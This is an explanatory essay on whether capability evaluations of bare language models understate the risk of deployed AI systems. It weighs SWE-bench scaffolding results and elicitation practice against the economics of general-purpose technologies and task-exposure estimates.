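# Do capability tests of bare AI models understate the risk of deployed systems?

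## Models, deployed systems and the argument to be tested

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It has no clock of its own. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) points out that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, cannot tell what time it is, but that it is easy to give it a watch. The watch would be a few lines of code that read the computer's clock and paste the time into the text the model receives. Someone who tested GPT-4 alone would record that it cannot tell the time, while someone who used a product with this code would find that the product can, even though the model is the same.

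AI companies and some governments test models for abilities that could be used to cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice make a biological weapon. If the testers leave out software that users will later have, the tests could understate what the deployed systems can do.

Eloundou and colleagues were writing about jobs, not safety tests. They discuss complementary software, which is software around a model that lets it do more. Their examples are GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and a legal research tool that guards against invented details about a case. They conclude that language models have the traits of a general-purpose technology, as printing and the steam engine did. Many sectors use such a technology, it keeps improving, and it makes innovation in those sectors more productive. Economists hold that general-purpose technologies yield most of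 their value through later inventions that build on them. Moving from that claim about value to one about danger takes several more steps, any of which could fail.

### One bug at four levels

Fixing a bug in a code repository, the collection of files that makes up a program, is an everyday task that shows what the added software does. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests models on this task using 2,294 real problems from 12 popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The model gets a written report of the problem, 195 words long on average, and a repository that averages 3,010 files and 438,000 lines. It must produce a patch, a list of changes to particular lines. The human fixes changed about 33 lines on average. The testers then apply the patch and run the project's own tests. At least one test that used to fail must now pass, and the patch must not break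 what worked before.

A *pretrained model* is one that developers have trained only to predict text. Given a bug report, it might continue with a patch or just as well with another user's complaint about the same bug. Jimenez and colleagues saw something like this with CodeLlama, Meta's family of open models for code. The off-the-shelf versions could not follow the instructions and typically returned placeholders or unrelated code. (This is rough evidence, since they do not specify which versions they tried, and Meta had trained one CodeLlama version to follow instructions.) After further training on about 10,000 pairs of problems and fixes, two CodeLlama models wrote patches that applied cleanly about half the time, and each solved 0.7% of the problems.

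A *bare model* has had further training to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and the user queries it directly, without tools. It cannot open the repository, so someone has to choose which files to paste into the prompt, and the model then writes the whole patch in one reply without running anything. Jimenez and colleagues chose the files with a keyword search, which in one setting missed every relevant file in almost half the cases. Anthropic's Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the problems when given the search results and 4.8% when given exactly the files that the human fix had changed. Even a bare model's score therefore depends partly on how well someone chose the contents of the prompt.

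The next addition is a *minimal agent loop*, a short program that sends the task to the model, runs the command the model writes in reply, adds the output to the conversation and prompts the model again. This repeats until the model submits a patch or reaches a limit on steps or cost. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the model only proposes an action. The program around it carries out the action or blocks it. The loop lets the model search for the faulty file, reproduce the bug and check its own fix.

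In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) measured the difference with one fixed model, GPT-4 Turbo, on a subset of 300 bugs. The model fixed 2.67% of them with files from a keyword search and no loop, 11% in a loop with an ordinary command line, and 18% with an interface the researchers had designed for it. That interface included a file viewer that showed 100 lines at a time and an editing command that rejected changes with syntax errors. A poorly designed tool could lower the score. One search tool, modelled on a human programmer's text editor, led the model to page through every match, which could use up its whole budget. The model fixed 12% of the bugs with that tool and 15.7% with no search tool.

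Those figures are out of date. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Claude Opus 5 solved 97% of a 500-problem subset in a minimal loop. By then Vals AI, which ranks models, had stopped running the test on new models because scores had clustered near the top.

The last is the *deployed system*, in which a product wraps the model in a much larger program and offers it to users. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven coding agents. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines and one tool, the command line. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, has 43 tools. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that without tools the model "can only respond with text". Inside Claude Code, a model asked to fix failing tests might run the test suite, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit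 them, and run the tests again. The product also condenses conversations that are too long for the model to take in, keeps notes between sessions, and can hand side tasks to subagents, which are further runs of the model that each start with a fresh conversation.

Some of this extra software is meant to reduce risk. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so that the user can undo the change. In one mode it asks permission before it runs commands; in another, a separate classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. Mini-SWE-agent's only safety controls are limits on cost and steps. Barbaste and colleagues think that the smallest agents differ from production systems mainly in areas such as safety, error recovery and cost control, and much less in how many tasks they complete. The Vals AI ranking fits that view, at least on this one benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8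 scored 88.6% in the minimal loop and 85.8% in Claude Code, so extra software does not always make a model more capable.

### What counts as the bare model

Writers on AI use "bare model", "base model" and "the model itself" loosely, for anything from a pretrained model to one that a program runs in a loop. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "base model" in some places for what comes out of pretraining and in others for what a company makes available at release. *ReCreate* (2026), a paper on the automatic design of scaffolds, applies the same term to GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained for chat. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a bare model is a released model that takes prompts and returns responses. The SWE-bench website has a ranking described as evaluating language models "directly", but every model in it runs inside mini-SWE-agent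 and has a command line. Vals AI uses the same program and says it puts the burden "squarely on the model".

The size of any undercount depends heavily on which of these senses of "bare model" we use. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo scored 18% with a purpose-built interface. With pasted-in files instead, it scored 15 percentage points lower, an undercount by a factor of almost seven. In a plain loop, it scored only 7 points lower. Both could pass for tests of the model alone. The useful sense is the narrow one, a released model that the tester queries directly, without tools or a loop. By Gringras's account, most of the safety benchmarks that researchers cite work this way. A claim about merely pretrained models would tell us little about anything the public can use.

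### Capability, elicitation and risk

A capability evaluation is a systematic test of which tasks a model or system can perform, and how well. A *scaffold* is the program that turns a model into an agent by managing its tools, context, memory and steps. Bengio and colleagues include the words "in specific conditions" in their definition of capabilities, and an agent's scaffold sets many of those conditions. "Harness" means nearly the same thing as "scaffold", but Barbaste and colleagues distinguish an *evaluation* harness, which wraps the whole agent to run it against a set of tasks.

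*Elicitation* means trying to get a model's best performance on a task. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes how the institute does this. Testers can write prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, give it a command line or internet access, generate several answers and keep the best, put it in a scaffold, or have several copies criticise one another. The institute warns that without elicitation, testers may significantly underestimate what a skilled or malicious user could get out of the model.

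A tester who elicits a model's capabilities well is therefore no longer testing a bare model, and a single published score seldom shows how much elicitation the tester did. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, objects that such scores mix what a model can do with what its scaffold lets it do. In that experiment, the choice of scaffold changed a single model's accuracy by as much as 28 points.

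Risk is a separate concept, which Bengio and colleagues define as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. *Deployed risk* is the likelihood and severity of harm from a system in use, given who uses it, what it can access and what safeguards apply. A coding agent with the passwords to a hospital's servers poses more risk than the same agent on a sealed test machine, though its SWE-bench score would be identical. Risk also depends on *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with the AI system than with their other resources, such as an ordinary internet connection.

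Economic value is another separate quantity. An agent that fixes bugs cheaply is worth a lot to a software firm, but its price and usefulness do not show whether it makes anyone better at attacking that firm.

People act on the results of these tests. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies released new models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year. These documents typically commit a company to particular safeguards once its models reach a stated level of ability, and a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of these practices legal requirements. Test results can also support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting, and a developer or regulator may base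 a release decision on it. If a score is too low, a model can appear to be below a threshold it has reached, and the safeguards tied to that threshold are not applied. A score that is too high may lead a company to restrict or hold back a model that would have done little harm.

### The argument

The economists' view of general-purpose technologies suggests that tests of bare models miss a good part of the danger. Written out in full, the inference has four premises:

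1. Language models are a general-purpose technology whose effects come largely through complementary software.
2. That software raises the ability to do harm as well as economic value.
3. Evaluators test models with less of that software than deployment will have.
4. Nothing else in deployment lowers risk by as much as the software raises it.

Therefore, bare-model evaluations systematically understate deployed risk.

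The first premise comes from economics and doesn't address harm. A tool could make a model far better at drafting contracts and no better at writing malware, so the argument needs a separate claim that the gains carry over to dangerous tasks. It also needs the claim about evaluators, because if testers already gave a model everything its users will have, the test would capture the software's effect, however large. Deployment also adds safeguards, such as Claude Code's classifier. If these reduce harm more than the tools increase it, the test may understate what the system can do while overstating how much harm it will cause.

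That last comparison is hard to make even in principle. A scaffold usually changes the measured success rate, while a safeguard or a lack of willing attackers changes how often anyone gets to try. These effects can't be put in a common unit until someone specifies a particular harm, who would attempt it and how.

People have to infer risk from an evaluation's score. A careful reader who knew that the tester had left out the tools could raise their estimate of the risk to account for them. The conclusion is about scores that people take more or less at face value.

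The argument's most demanding claim is that bare-model tests understate risk systematically, like a bathroom scale that always reads a kilogram light. Averaging repeated weighings helps with a scale that wobbles by a kilogram either way, but it does not remove a consistent bias, which the owner can correct only by knowing its direction and rough size. Large differences between scaffolds do not by themselves establish such a bias, because changing the scaffold can raise or lower scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that models' scores rose significantly when the research group upgraded its scaffolding, test environments and token limits (caps on how much text a model may process) in February 2026, so the earlier tests had erred in the direction the argument predicts. In the SWE-agent experiments, however, adding a clumsy search tool lowered scores.

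Bengio and colleagues describe a gap in the opposite direction, in which tests before deployment often seem to overstate how useful a system will be because they leave out much of the complexity of real work. Tests could overstate usefulness and still understate risk, since an agent too unreliable for office work might still help a patient attacker who needs it to succeed only once. Showing this would take evidence about attackers, which rising scores on bug fixes don't provide. For the conclusion to hold, better software has to raise dangerous abilities in most cases, across different models and tasks, and the risk in actual use has to rise with them.

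## How general-purpose technologies depend on downstream innovation

The argument's first premise rests on an idea economists developed for steam engines, electric motors and computer chips. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies*, asked why a few inventions seem to have driven growth across whole economies for decades. The growth models of the time did little to explain this because they did not distinguish the microprocessor from other electronic devices.

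Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's account of general-purpose technologies rests on three properties: wide use, continuing improvement and a spur to innovation among users. Eloundou and colleagues later ascribed the same properties to language models. General-purpose technologies spread widely because each performs a generic function that many products and processes need. Steam engines and electric motors supply continuous rotary motion, and chips carry out binary logic. The technology spurs users to innovate, and their inventions in turn make it more profitable to improve the technology. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call this link *innovational complementarity*.

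*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of a general-purpose technology to generative AI and contrasts such technologies with the light bulb. The light bulb raised productivity growth while people were adopting it, but not after the market was full. A general-purpose technology raises productivity growth for longer because people keep inventing things that build on it.

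### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In most factories of the 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned long iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. As Devine recounts in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), this system determined the layout of the building, because machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

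The first manufacturers to buy large electric motors mostly just replaced the steam engine and kept the shafts, belts and pulleys. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, which the engineering professor F. B. Crocker visited in 1895, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. The owners could now bring in power over wires from a dam upriver, but the work inside the mill went on as before.

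Cheaper power alone could not have saved manufacturers much. By Devine's figures, fuel for generating electricity was 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making a product. Manufacturers who split their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft, typically saved 20 to 25% of their coal. Even at the top of both ranges, the saving was less than 1% of the total cost.

The larger gains came when manufacturers put a motor on each machine and took the shafts down. They could then arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. Overhead cranes could carry parts anywhere in the building, and lamps could hang where the belts had been. In 1901 Crocker wrote that manufacturers who had made the change often reported output gains of 20 or 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These were estimates that enthusiasts gave at engineering meetings, and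 nobody had run a controlled comparison. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

These gains required much further invention. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts and pulleys, and in 1904 an engineer was still calling for "a complete re-design" around the motor. A 1928 textbook described only a trend in that direction. Many customers also needed help using what they had bought, and from 1905 the Detroit Edison Company lent manufacturers motors and did the engineering work for free. Electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in US manufacturing in 1899, about 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg put the share at over 80% by 1930.

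An engineer could have tested electric power at Taftville by replacing the motor with a steam engine and leaving all the shafts in place. That test would have measured the difference in running costs accurately, but it would not have shown the 20 or 30% gain.

### How the two sides push each other

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg turn this history into a mathematical model. One firm makes the general-purpose technology and chooses its quality, *z*. Firms in many other sectors buy it at a price, *w*, and each sector chooses the level of its own technology, *T*. In one of their examples, *z* includes the speed and transistor count of a microprocessor, and *T* is the performance of the personal computers that other companies build around it. For language models, *z* would be the quality of the model and *T* the quality of the complementary software.

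A user's gross payoff, π(*w*, *z*, *T*), is what the user earns before paying for its own research. The payoff rises with *z* and *T* and falls with the price, *w*. Research costs *C*(*T*), and each further step costs more than the one before. The user chooses the *T* that maximises π(*w*, *z*, *T*) − *C*(*T*), so it keeps improving its technology until the next improvement would cost as much as it brings in.

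The crucial assumption is that the cross-derivative of the payoff is positive:

∂²π / ∂*z*∂*T* > 0

This means that an extra unit of *T* is worth more when *z* is higher. For instance, a faster chip makes designing a better computer around it more worthwhile. The inequality is innovational complementarity in mathematical form, which Bresnahan and Trajtenberg assume rather than derive.

If it holds, a rise in *z* makes the next step of *T* worth more than it costs, so the user takes that step. A *reaction function* gives one side's best choice for each choice the other side might make, and here the user's reaction function slopes upward:

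d*T*/d*z* = π<sub>*zT*</sub> / (*C*<sub>*TT*</sub> − π<sub>*TT*</sub>)

The subscripts mark derivatives. The numerator is the strength of the complementarity, and the denominator measures how fast further improvements in *T* become expensive or bring smaller returns. Users therefore respond most to a better technology when the complementarity is strong and their own improvements stay cheap.

The producer's reaction function also slopes upward, given a similar assumption about demand. When users have better technology of their own, they buy more of the general-purpose technology and will pay more for quality, so the producer has a reason to raise *z*. Users respond by raising *T* again, and the process continues until neither side would gain from a further increase.

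A higher *z* also attracts new users. A sector adopts the technology only if it can at least cover its research costs, and more sectors can do so as quality rises or the price falls. Manufacturers first used transistors in hearing aids, then in radios, and later in televisions and computers. Chips also came to control the mixing of fuel and air in car engines, which few people in the early days of transistors would have thought of as a computing task. Sewing and polishing had seemed equally unlikely uses for rotary motion.

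As a result, a market left to itself produces what Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call "too little, too late" innovation. If the producer sells at cost, users keep the full return on their own improvements, but the producer earns nothing to pay for research. A higher price can fund research but takes part of the users' return, so no single price gives both sides the full return on what they invent. Users also benefit one another without being paid for it, since each new customer gives the producer another reason to improve the product they all buy. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg prove that *z*, every user's *T* and the number of using sectors all end up lower than is best for society as a whole. The proof assumes that the producer's share of the gains does not grow as quality rises, which they consider plausible but not certain.

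In one model, the makers of a general-purpose technology and the firms that build on it take turns innovating, with each side developing its next generation around what the other has just released. The less each side can foresee of the other's plans, the less it innovates at every step, and the lower the level at which the process settles. In the extreme case, where neither side can foresee anything, each acts as if the other will not innovate further. In the early 1990s, makers of personal computers had partial foresight: they knew that Intel's next chip was due in late 1992 and would have about two million transistors. They could start designing on that basis, but some of the work had to wait until they had the chip and could try it in different configurations.

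### What a test misses when users stand still

A much simpler version with made-up numbers shows how leaving out the users' response affects a measurement. Suppose the gross payoff is *zT*, the cost of research is *T*²/2, and the price is ignored. Each extra unit of *T* then brings in *z* and costs *T*, so the user stops at *T* = *z*. Now suppose *z*, the quality of the technology, doubles from 1 to 2.

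| | *z* | *T* | Gross payoff *zT* | Research cost *T*²/2 | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After it, *T* held fixed | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| After it, *T* adjusted | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The gross payoff doubles if *T* is held fixed and quadruples once the user has adjusted. Starting from 1, that is a rise of 1 rather than 3, so holding *T* fixed captures only a third of the total. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's method splits the total rise into three parts. The better technology and the better user technology would each have contributed 1 alone, and the remaining 1 appears only because both improved together.

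Testing a bare model is equivalent to holding downstream technology (*T*) fixed. The tester gives every model the same minimal setup, so the scores reflect changes in the model itself (*z*) but not what people would build in response.

The exact numbers depend on the functions chosen. If research costs *T*³/3, so that further improvements get expensive faster, the user raises *T* only to the square root of *z*, and the gross payoff reaches about 2.8 instead of 4. The gap between keeping *T* fixed and adjusting it is also smaller after costs. In the table, the net payoff is 1.5 with *T* fixed and 2 with *T* adjusted. The gap almost disappears for a small improvement. If *z* rises by a tenth, the net payoff goes from 0.5 to 0.6 with *T* fixed and to 0.605 with *T* adjusted, because the user had already chosen a *T* that suited the old *z*, and a slight change in *T* brings in little more than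 it costs.

The choice between the gross and net figures depends on who pays for the software. The gross figure is the better guide for an attacker who downloads a free agent, because the attacker has no development cost to recover, unlike a company that builds its own.

### Sowing, reaping and the J-curve

If so much of the value comes from users' inventions, that value should take time to appear. In *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (1998), Helpman and Trajtenberg model growth as a series of two-phase cycles. When a new general-purpose technology arrives, people invest in complementary inputs, and meanwhile output and productivity grow slowly or even fall. Growth picks up only once enough of these inputs exist. In their companion paper, *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, sectors adopt the technology one after another, and each adoption sets off its own cycle before the economy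 reaches a period of sustained growth.

*General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that US manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

David and Wright attribute much of the delay to old buildings. A mill designed around shafts still worked, and tearing it down to save on handling and power did not pay. Owners often just added motors to their existing mills, and the full gains came only with the new plants of the 1920s. Electricity from central power stations had also become much cheaper by then. But David and Wright credit electricity with only part of the gains. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, industrial wages had risen by 50 to 70% relative to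 other prices in about a decade, and employers had begun to choose and keep workers more carefully. These changes came at the same time as the new factories, so the jump from 1% to 5% is an upper limit on the effect of electrification, and the actual effect was probably smaller.

The economic historian Paul David had already used the episode to explain the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David's *Computer and Dynamo* compares the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) lists what has to change before a new general-purpose technology raises productivity, including physical plant, workers' skills, forms of organisation, regulation and even habits of mind. He writes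 that these changes typically take "decades, rather than years", and that a good outcome is not assured, since firms also put resources into approaches that fail. The IMF (2025) still explains slow productivity growth after such inventions in much the same way.

A dominant supplier can also slow innovation. Bresnahan and Yin (2010), in *Reallocating innovative resources around growth bottlenecks*, describe how IBM and its large customers first made rapid progress together with the mainframe computer, but IBM's position later held back technical change. The bottleneck eased through minicomputers and workstations, which other firms had developed for customers the mainframe served badly.

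Part of the dip in measured productivity is an accounting error. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) note in *The Productivity J-Curve* that companies adopting a new technology spend heavily on things that seldom appear on a balance sheet, such as retraining staff and redesigning how work gets done. Suppose a firm takes ten of its hundred workers off production to redesign its process. Statisticians see a hundred workers making fewer goods and record a fall in productivity, although ten of them are building something of lasting value. Years later, the firm makes more goods with the same hundred workers, and statisticians credit the whole increase to productivity because they never counted the new process as capital. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

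Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the hidden investment from share prices. If a company's market value rises by more than its recorded investment, they treat the difference as a sign of intangible assets that came with that investment. This method is only as accurate as the stock market's valuation of companies. In the revised working paper, they find that after correcting for intangibles related to computer hardware and software, US productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The version published in 2021 has the same figure for 2017. The effects they found for AI were small but growing.

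Productivity statistics leave out complementary investment, so they understate growth early on and overstate it later, a pattern known as the J-curve. Safety tests of bare AI models also leave out complementary investment, but the argument that they understate risk depends on the error always running in the same direction, which the J-curve does not show.

### Is the category any use?

Some economic historians doubt that general-purpose technologies form a real category. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey defend the concept in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* and take Alexander Field as the representative critic. Field questioned whether steam, electricity and computers have enough in common to be grouped together. He pointed out that a single-purpose invention such as the cotton gin can have large effects, and that the felt-tipped pen has many uses but little importance.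 He also thought theorists had the history wrong, because the critical invention for commercial electric power was the steam turbine, not the dynamo.

Bekar and colleagues reply that every theory groups unlike things together, and that economists talk usefully about monopolies even though no two are the same. They replace the original three properties with six. One is that the technology has no close substitutes, which rules out the felt-tipped pen. They accept that other inventions can matter just as much. As for the dynamo, they say that a general-purpose technology is an evolving body of knowledge, so it is a mistake to look for the one machine that started it.

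The category of general-purpose technologies is broad. Bekar and colleagues include the three-masted sailing ship, and an earlier list by the same economists ranged from the waterwheel to lasers and the internet. David and Wright, who use the concept themselves, worried that it "may be getting out of hand".

Other critics have looked for the effects in data. Moser and Nicholas studied patents in 2004 and concluded that electricity did not qualify as a general-purpose technology, because later inventions in other fields cited electrical patents less widely than the theory predicts. Bekar and colleagues persuasively reply that an inventor who patents a household appliance does not cite electricity, and that many parts of the redesigned factory were never patented.

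Ristuccia and Solomou argued in 2014 that electricity brought only modest productivity gains and that this undermined the theory of general-purpose technologies. Bekar and colleagues respond that the theory does not have to predict a slump or a surge in productivity. The models that made a slump inevitable assumed that only one general-purpose technology exists at a time and that everyone recognises it when it arrives. In newer simulations, several such technologies overlap and their effects on the economy often cancel out. Lasers spread from hospitals to shop tills without visible disruption because they fitted into the existing economy.

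This defence has a drawback. Bekar and colleagues hold that research can show that a technology belongs in the category but can hardly ever rule it out, and that people often cannot tell in advance which new technologies will qualify. If neither patents nor productivity figures can count against the label, applying it to language models tells us very little. The useful part of the theory is the complementarity, which AI researchers can test directly by giving a weaker and a stronger model the same software improvement and seeing which one gains more.

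### From returns on innovation to test scores

The payoff in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model is money. A user of the technology can earn more by producing the same thing faster or more cheaply, without being able to do anything new. The locomotive works, for example, made locomotives both before and after it switched to electricity. A capability test measures whether a system can complete a task at all, so a large economic gain may not change the result. Whether language models are general-purpose technologies is a separate empirical question.

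The model doesn't include harm either, which is why the argument needs its second premise. The using sectors are those that can earn a return by doing their own research. A criminal gang that develops its own hacking tools might meet that definition, but a lone person with a grudge would not.

The cross-derivative could also be negative for some software. Part of a scaffold makes up for a model's weaknesses, for example by breaking a task into steps that the model cannot plan itself. That code loses its value when a better model can plan, because *z* has replaced *T* instead of raising the return to it. A test without the code would then understate the old model by more than the new one. Tools that give a model something it could never have on its own, such as access to a live database, are more likely to fit the original assumption. "Complementary software" covers both kinds, so the theory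 does not determine in general whether the undercount grows or shrinks as models improve.

Where the assumption does hold, the theory implies that a test can miss better performance on tasks that the testers already measure, as in the worked example. It can also miss uses that nobody had listed, because the set of sectors using the technology grows with *z*. Better scaffolding during a test helps only with the first problem, since a tester with excellent tools still has to decide which tasks to try. New uses are also found by many different organizations. Bresnahan and Yin note that in business computing, some applications came from specialist firms such as SAP and others from companies' own computer departments, so even the maker of the underlying technology would have struggled to list them all.

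When a model comes out, the available software suits its predecessors, and developers can't build some of the software for the new model until they can try it, just as computer makers had to wait for Intel's chip. A test at release that uses the best existing tools can therefore be accurate that day but too low a year later. Electric motors took about 45 years to get from their first factory to 78% of capacity. Whether AI shortens the wait is an open question, and a long wait would also delay any harm that depends on the missing software. Either way, a score from a test at release should include the date, because the theory gives no reason to expect *T* to stay at its level during the test.

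## Estimates of what language models can do with and without added software

Eloundou and colleagues estimated how many work tasks a language model could speed up, first by itself and then with added software, to find out whether language models are a general-purpose technology. Three of the four authors had ties to OpenAI, which made the models they assessed. The team used O\*NET, a US government database that divides 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks and links many of those tasks to 2,087 broader work activities.

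In their terms, a task is *exposed* if access to a language model would cut the time it takes by at least half, and whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Raters put each task in one of three classes:

- E0, no exposure: a model would not halve the time, or would make the result worse.
- E1, direct exposure: the model alone would halve the time.
- E2, exposure through added software: the model alone would not halve the time, but software that someone could build on top of it would.

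"Alone" meant OpenAI's most powerful model in a simple chat window. It could take in at most 2,000 words and had no information from the past year unless the user pasted it in. Raters used the label E3 for tasks that needed a system for reading or creating images, and the analysis counts those tasks with E2.

Suppose a teacher has 30 essays to grade. The task isn't physical and doesn't require meeting anyone, either of which would point to E0. A model alone could comment on a single essay, and the rubric lists feedback on documents as a direct use. But a whole class's essays would run far past 2,000 words, so the teacher would have to paste them in one at a time with the grading criteria and keep track of the results. A rater could reasonably doubt that this saves half the time. E2 only requires that it be "easy to imagine" software that would save that much. Grading the essays is therefore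 E2, because the rubric's own examples include a program that takes a teacher's criteria and all the essays and returns a letter grade for each.

Eloundou and colleagues turned these labels into three measures, which count an E2 task like this one as 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively. The researchers and annotators who had reviewed OpenAI's models before rated all the activities and some of the tasks. They also used an early version of GPT-4 to rate every task.

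| Measure | Counts | Mean across tasks, human raters | Mean across tasks, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | E1 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| β | E1 plus half of E2 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| ζ | E1 plus E2 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

Added software thus triples or quadruples the share of tasks that a language model could speed up. The version of the study published in *Science* in 2024 shows a larger increase. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that a model with a simple interface could affect over half the tasks in 1.8% of jobs, and that this share rises to just over 46% of jobs with current and likely future software. Much of that 25-fold rise is due to the cut-off at half. The model alone could speed up about 14% of tasks in the average occupation, so few occupations come near half. With software, the average is 46% by the human ratings and 55% by GPT-4's, so many occupations are close to the cut-off, and a modest change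 in the ratings could move them across it.

### How far the raters agreed

Human raters and GPT-4 put almost the same share of tasks in E1, but they mostly picked different ones. They agreed on whether a task belonged in E1 81% of the time, compared with the 75% expected if each had picked about 15% of tasks at random. The correlation between their ratings was only 0.22. These figures imply that GPT-4 chose only about a third of the tasks that people had put in E1. GPT-4 judged that the model alone could halve the time for every task mathematicians do, while the human raters judged that every task could be halved only when they counted added software.

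The two agreed 82% of the time on E1 and E2 combined, against about 50% by chance, and the correlation was 0.65. So the raters had similar views on which tasks a language model could speed up, with or without further software, but they differed considerably on which tasks needed that software, and that distinction matters for tests of bare models.

Part of the problem is that the human raters mostly labelled activities without knowing which occupation they belonged to. Casino cashiers and online merchants both "execute sales or other financial transactions", but the cashier does it in person and the merchant at a computer. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their raters knew language models well but knew much less about many of the occupations. Newer models don't solve the problem by themselves. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet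 and Sheffi (2026) changed only the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and the labels changed for more than 20% of tasks. When they gave the models news articles and research abstracts to work from, the labels changed for fewer than 1.6% of tasks.

### Software that nobody had built

The E2 ratings are predictions, since nobody built the software and timed people using it. In some of the rubric's worked examples, missing software is not really the obstacle. Booking a restaurant table is rated E2, even though, according to the rubric, booking services already exist and it's unclear what a language model would add. Negotiating contracts is also rated E2, but many people would have to agree to use the new tools. Prescribing drugs has the same rating, although a human would still have to make the final decision. Eloundou and colleagues treat ζ, which counts every E2 task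 in full, as an upper bound.

Their preferred measure, β, counts each E2 task as half, to allow for the extra investment it needs. This weight is a convention, and it greatly affects the results. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) recalculated the results with other weights. They also had seven open models rate the tasks again using a rubric updated for 2026, and gave the models articles, abstracts and facts about working conditions. The table gives the number of US workers, in millions, in occupations that score above 0.5.

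| Weight on E2 | GPT-4's 2023 ratings | 2026 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 |

With the 2023 ratings, changing only the weight moves the count from 5.5 million workers to 74.1 million. *Extending "GPTs Are GPTs" to Firms* (Labaschin, Eloundou and colleagues, 2025) applied the original ratings to companies and found a similar pattern, with exposure differing more between the categories than within any one of them.

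Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the weight, because it depends on how much credit one wants to give to software that doesn't exist yet. That seems right for a count made on a given day. But the original ratings are now three years old, so researchers can check how much of the predicted exposure has appeared.

### How much of it has appeared

Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) compares the 2023 ratings with records of what people do with Claude. Tasks rated E1 made up 68% of use and tasks rated E0 only 3%, which leaves about 29% for E2. The raters were therefore good at identifying work that people would not bring to a language model, though much of that work is physical and so was easy to rule out. E2 contains two to three times as many tasks as E1, so the average E1 task saw roughly five to seven times as much use as the average E2 task.

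Anthropic also built a stricter measure, which counts a task only if it passes a minimum level of work-related use and gives less weight to uses where a person stays closely involved. By this measure, Claude covered 33% of tasks in computing and mathematics, where the 2023 ratings had predicted 94%. The measure can't fully test those ratings because it is partly built from them. As *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) explains, the measure scores every task with a β below 0.5 as zero, about 44% of the total, however much people use Claude for it.

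It can still show how many of the predicted tasks have appeared. Mouchel and colleagues examined one sample of 3,391 tasks, of which the 2023 ratings had put 1,863 in E1 or E2. Only 257 of those 1,863, or 14%, had enough Claude use to count. Whether a task was rated E1 or E2 hardly helped predict whether it was one of the 257. Given one task with enough use and one without, the rating would rank them correctly 54% of the time, with ties broken at random. These numbers imply that roughly one in eight E2 tasks had passed the threshold by late 2025.

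That estimate could be wrong in either direction. It misses a lawyer who uses a specialised research service, and everyone who uses another company's model. But people who use Claude for a task don't necessarily finish it in half the time, and someone may have asked about an E2 task in an ordinary chat window, without special software. Legal limits and the need to check results also keep people from using models for tasks that the models could speed up. For example, the 2023 ratings put authorising drug refills in E1, but Anthropic had never seen Claude do it.

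Other evidence on AI use also has problems. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) compared AI use in each occupation with official forecasts of job growth. The link was positive with Claude data from December 2024 and negative with data from two months later, though neither result was distinguishable from zero. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) found that workers in more exposed jobs were more likely to report using AI. Accounting for their use of other technology removed about a third of that link, which suggests that exposure scores partly identify people who already work with a lot of software.

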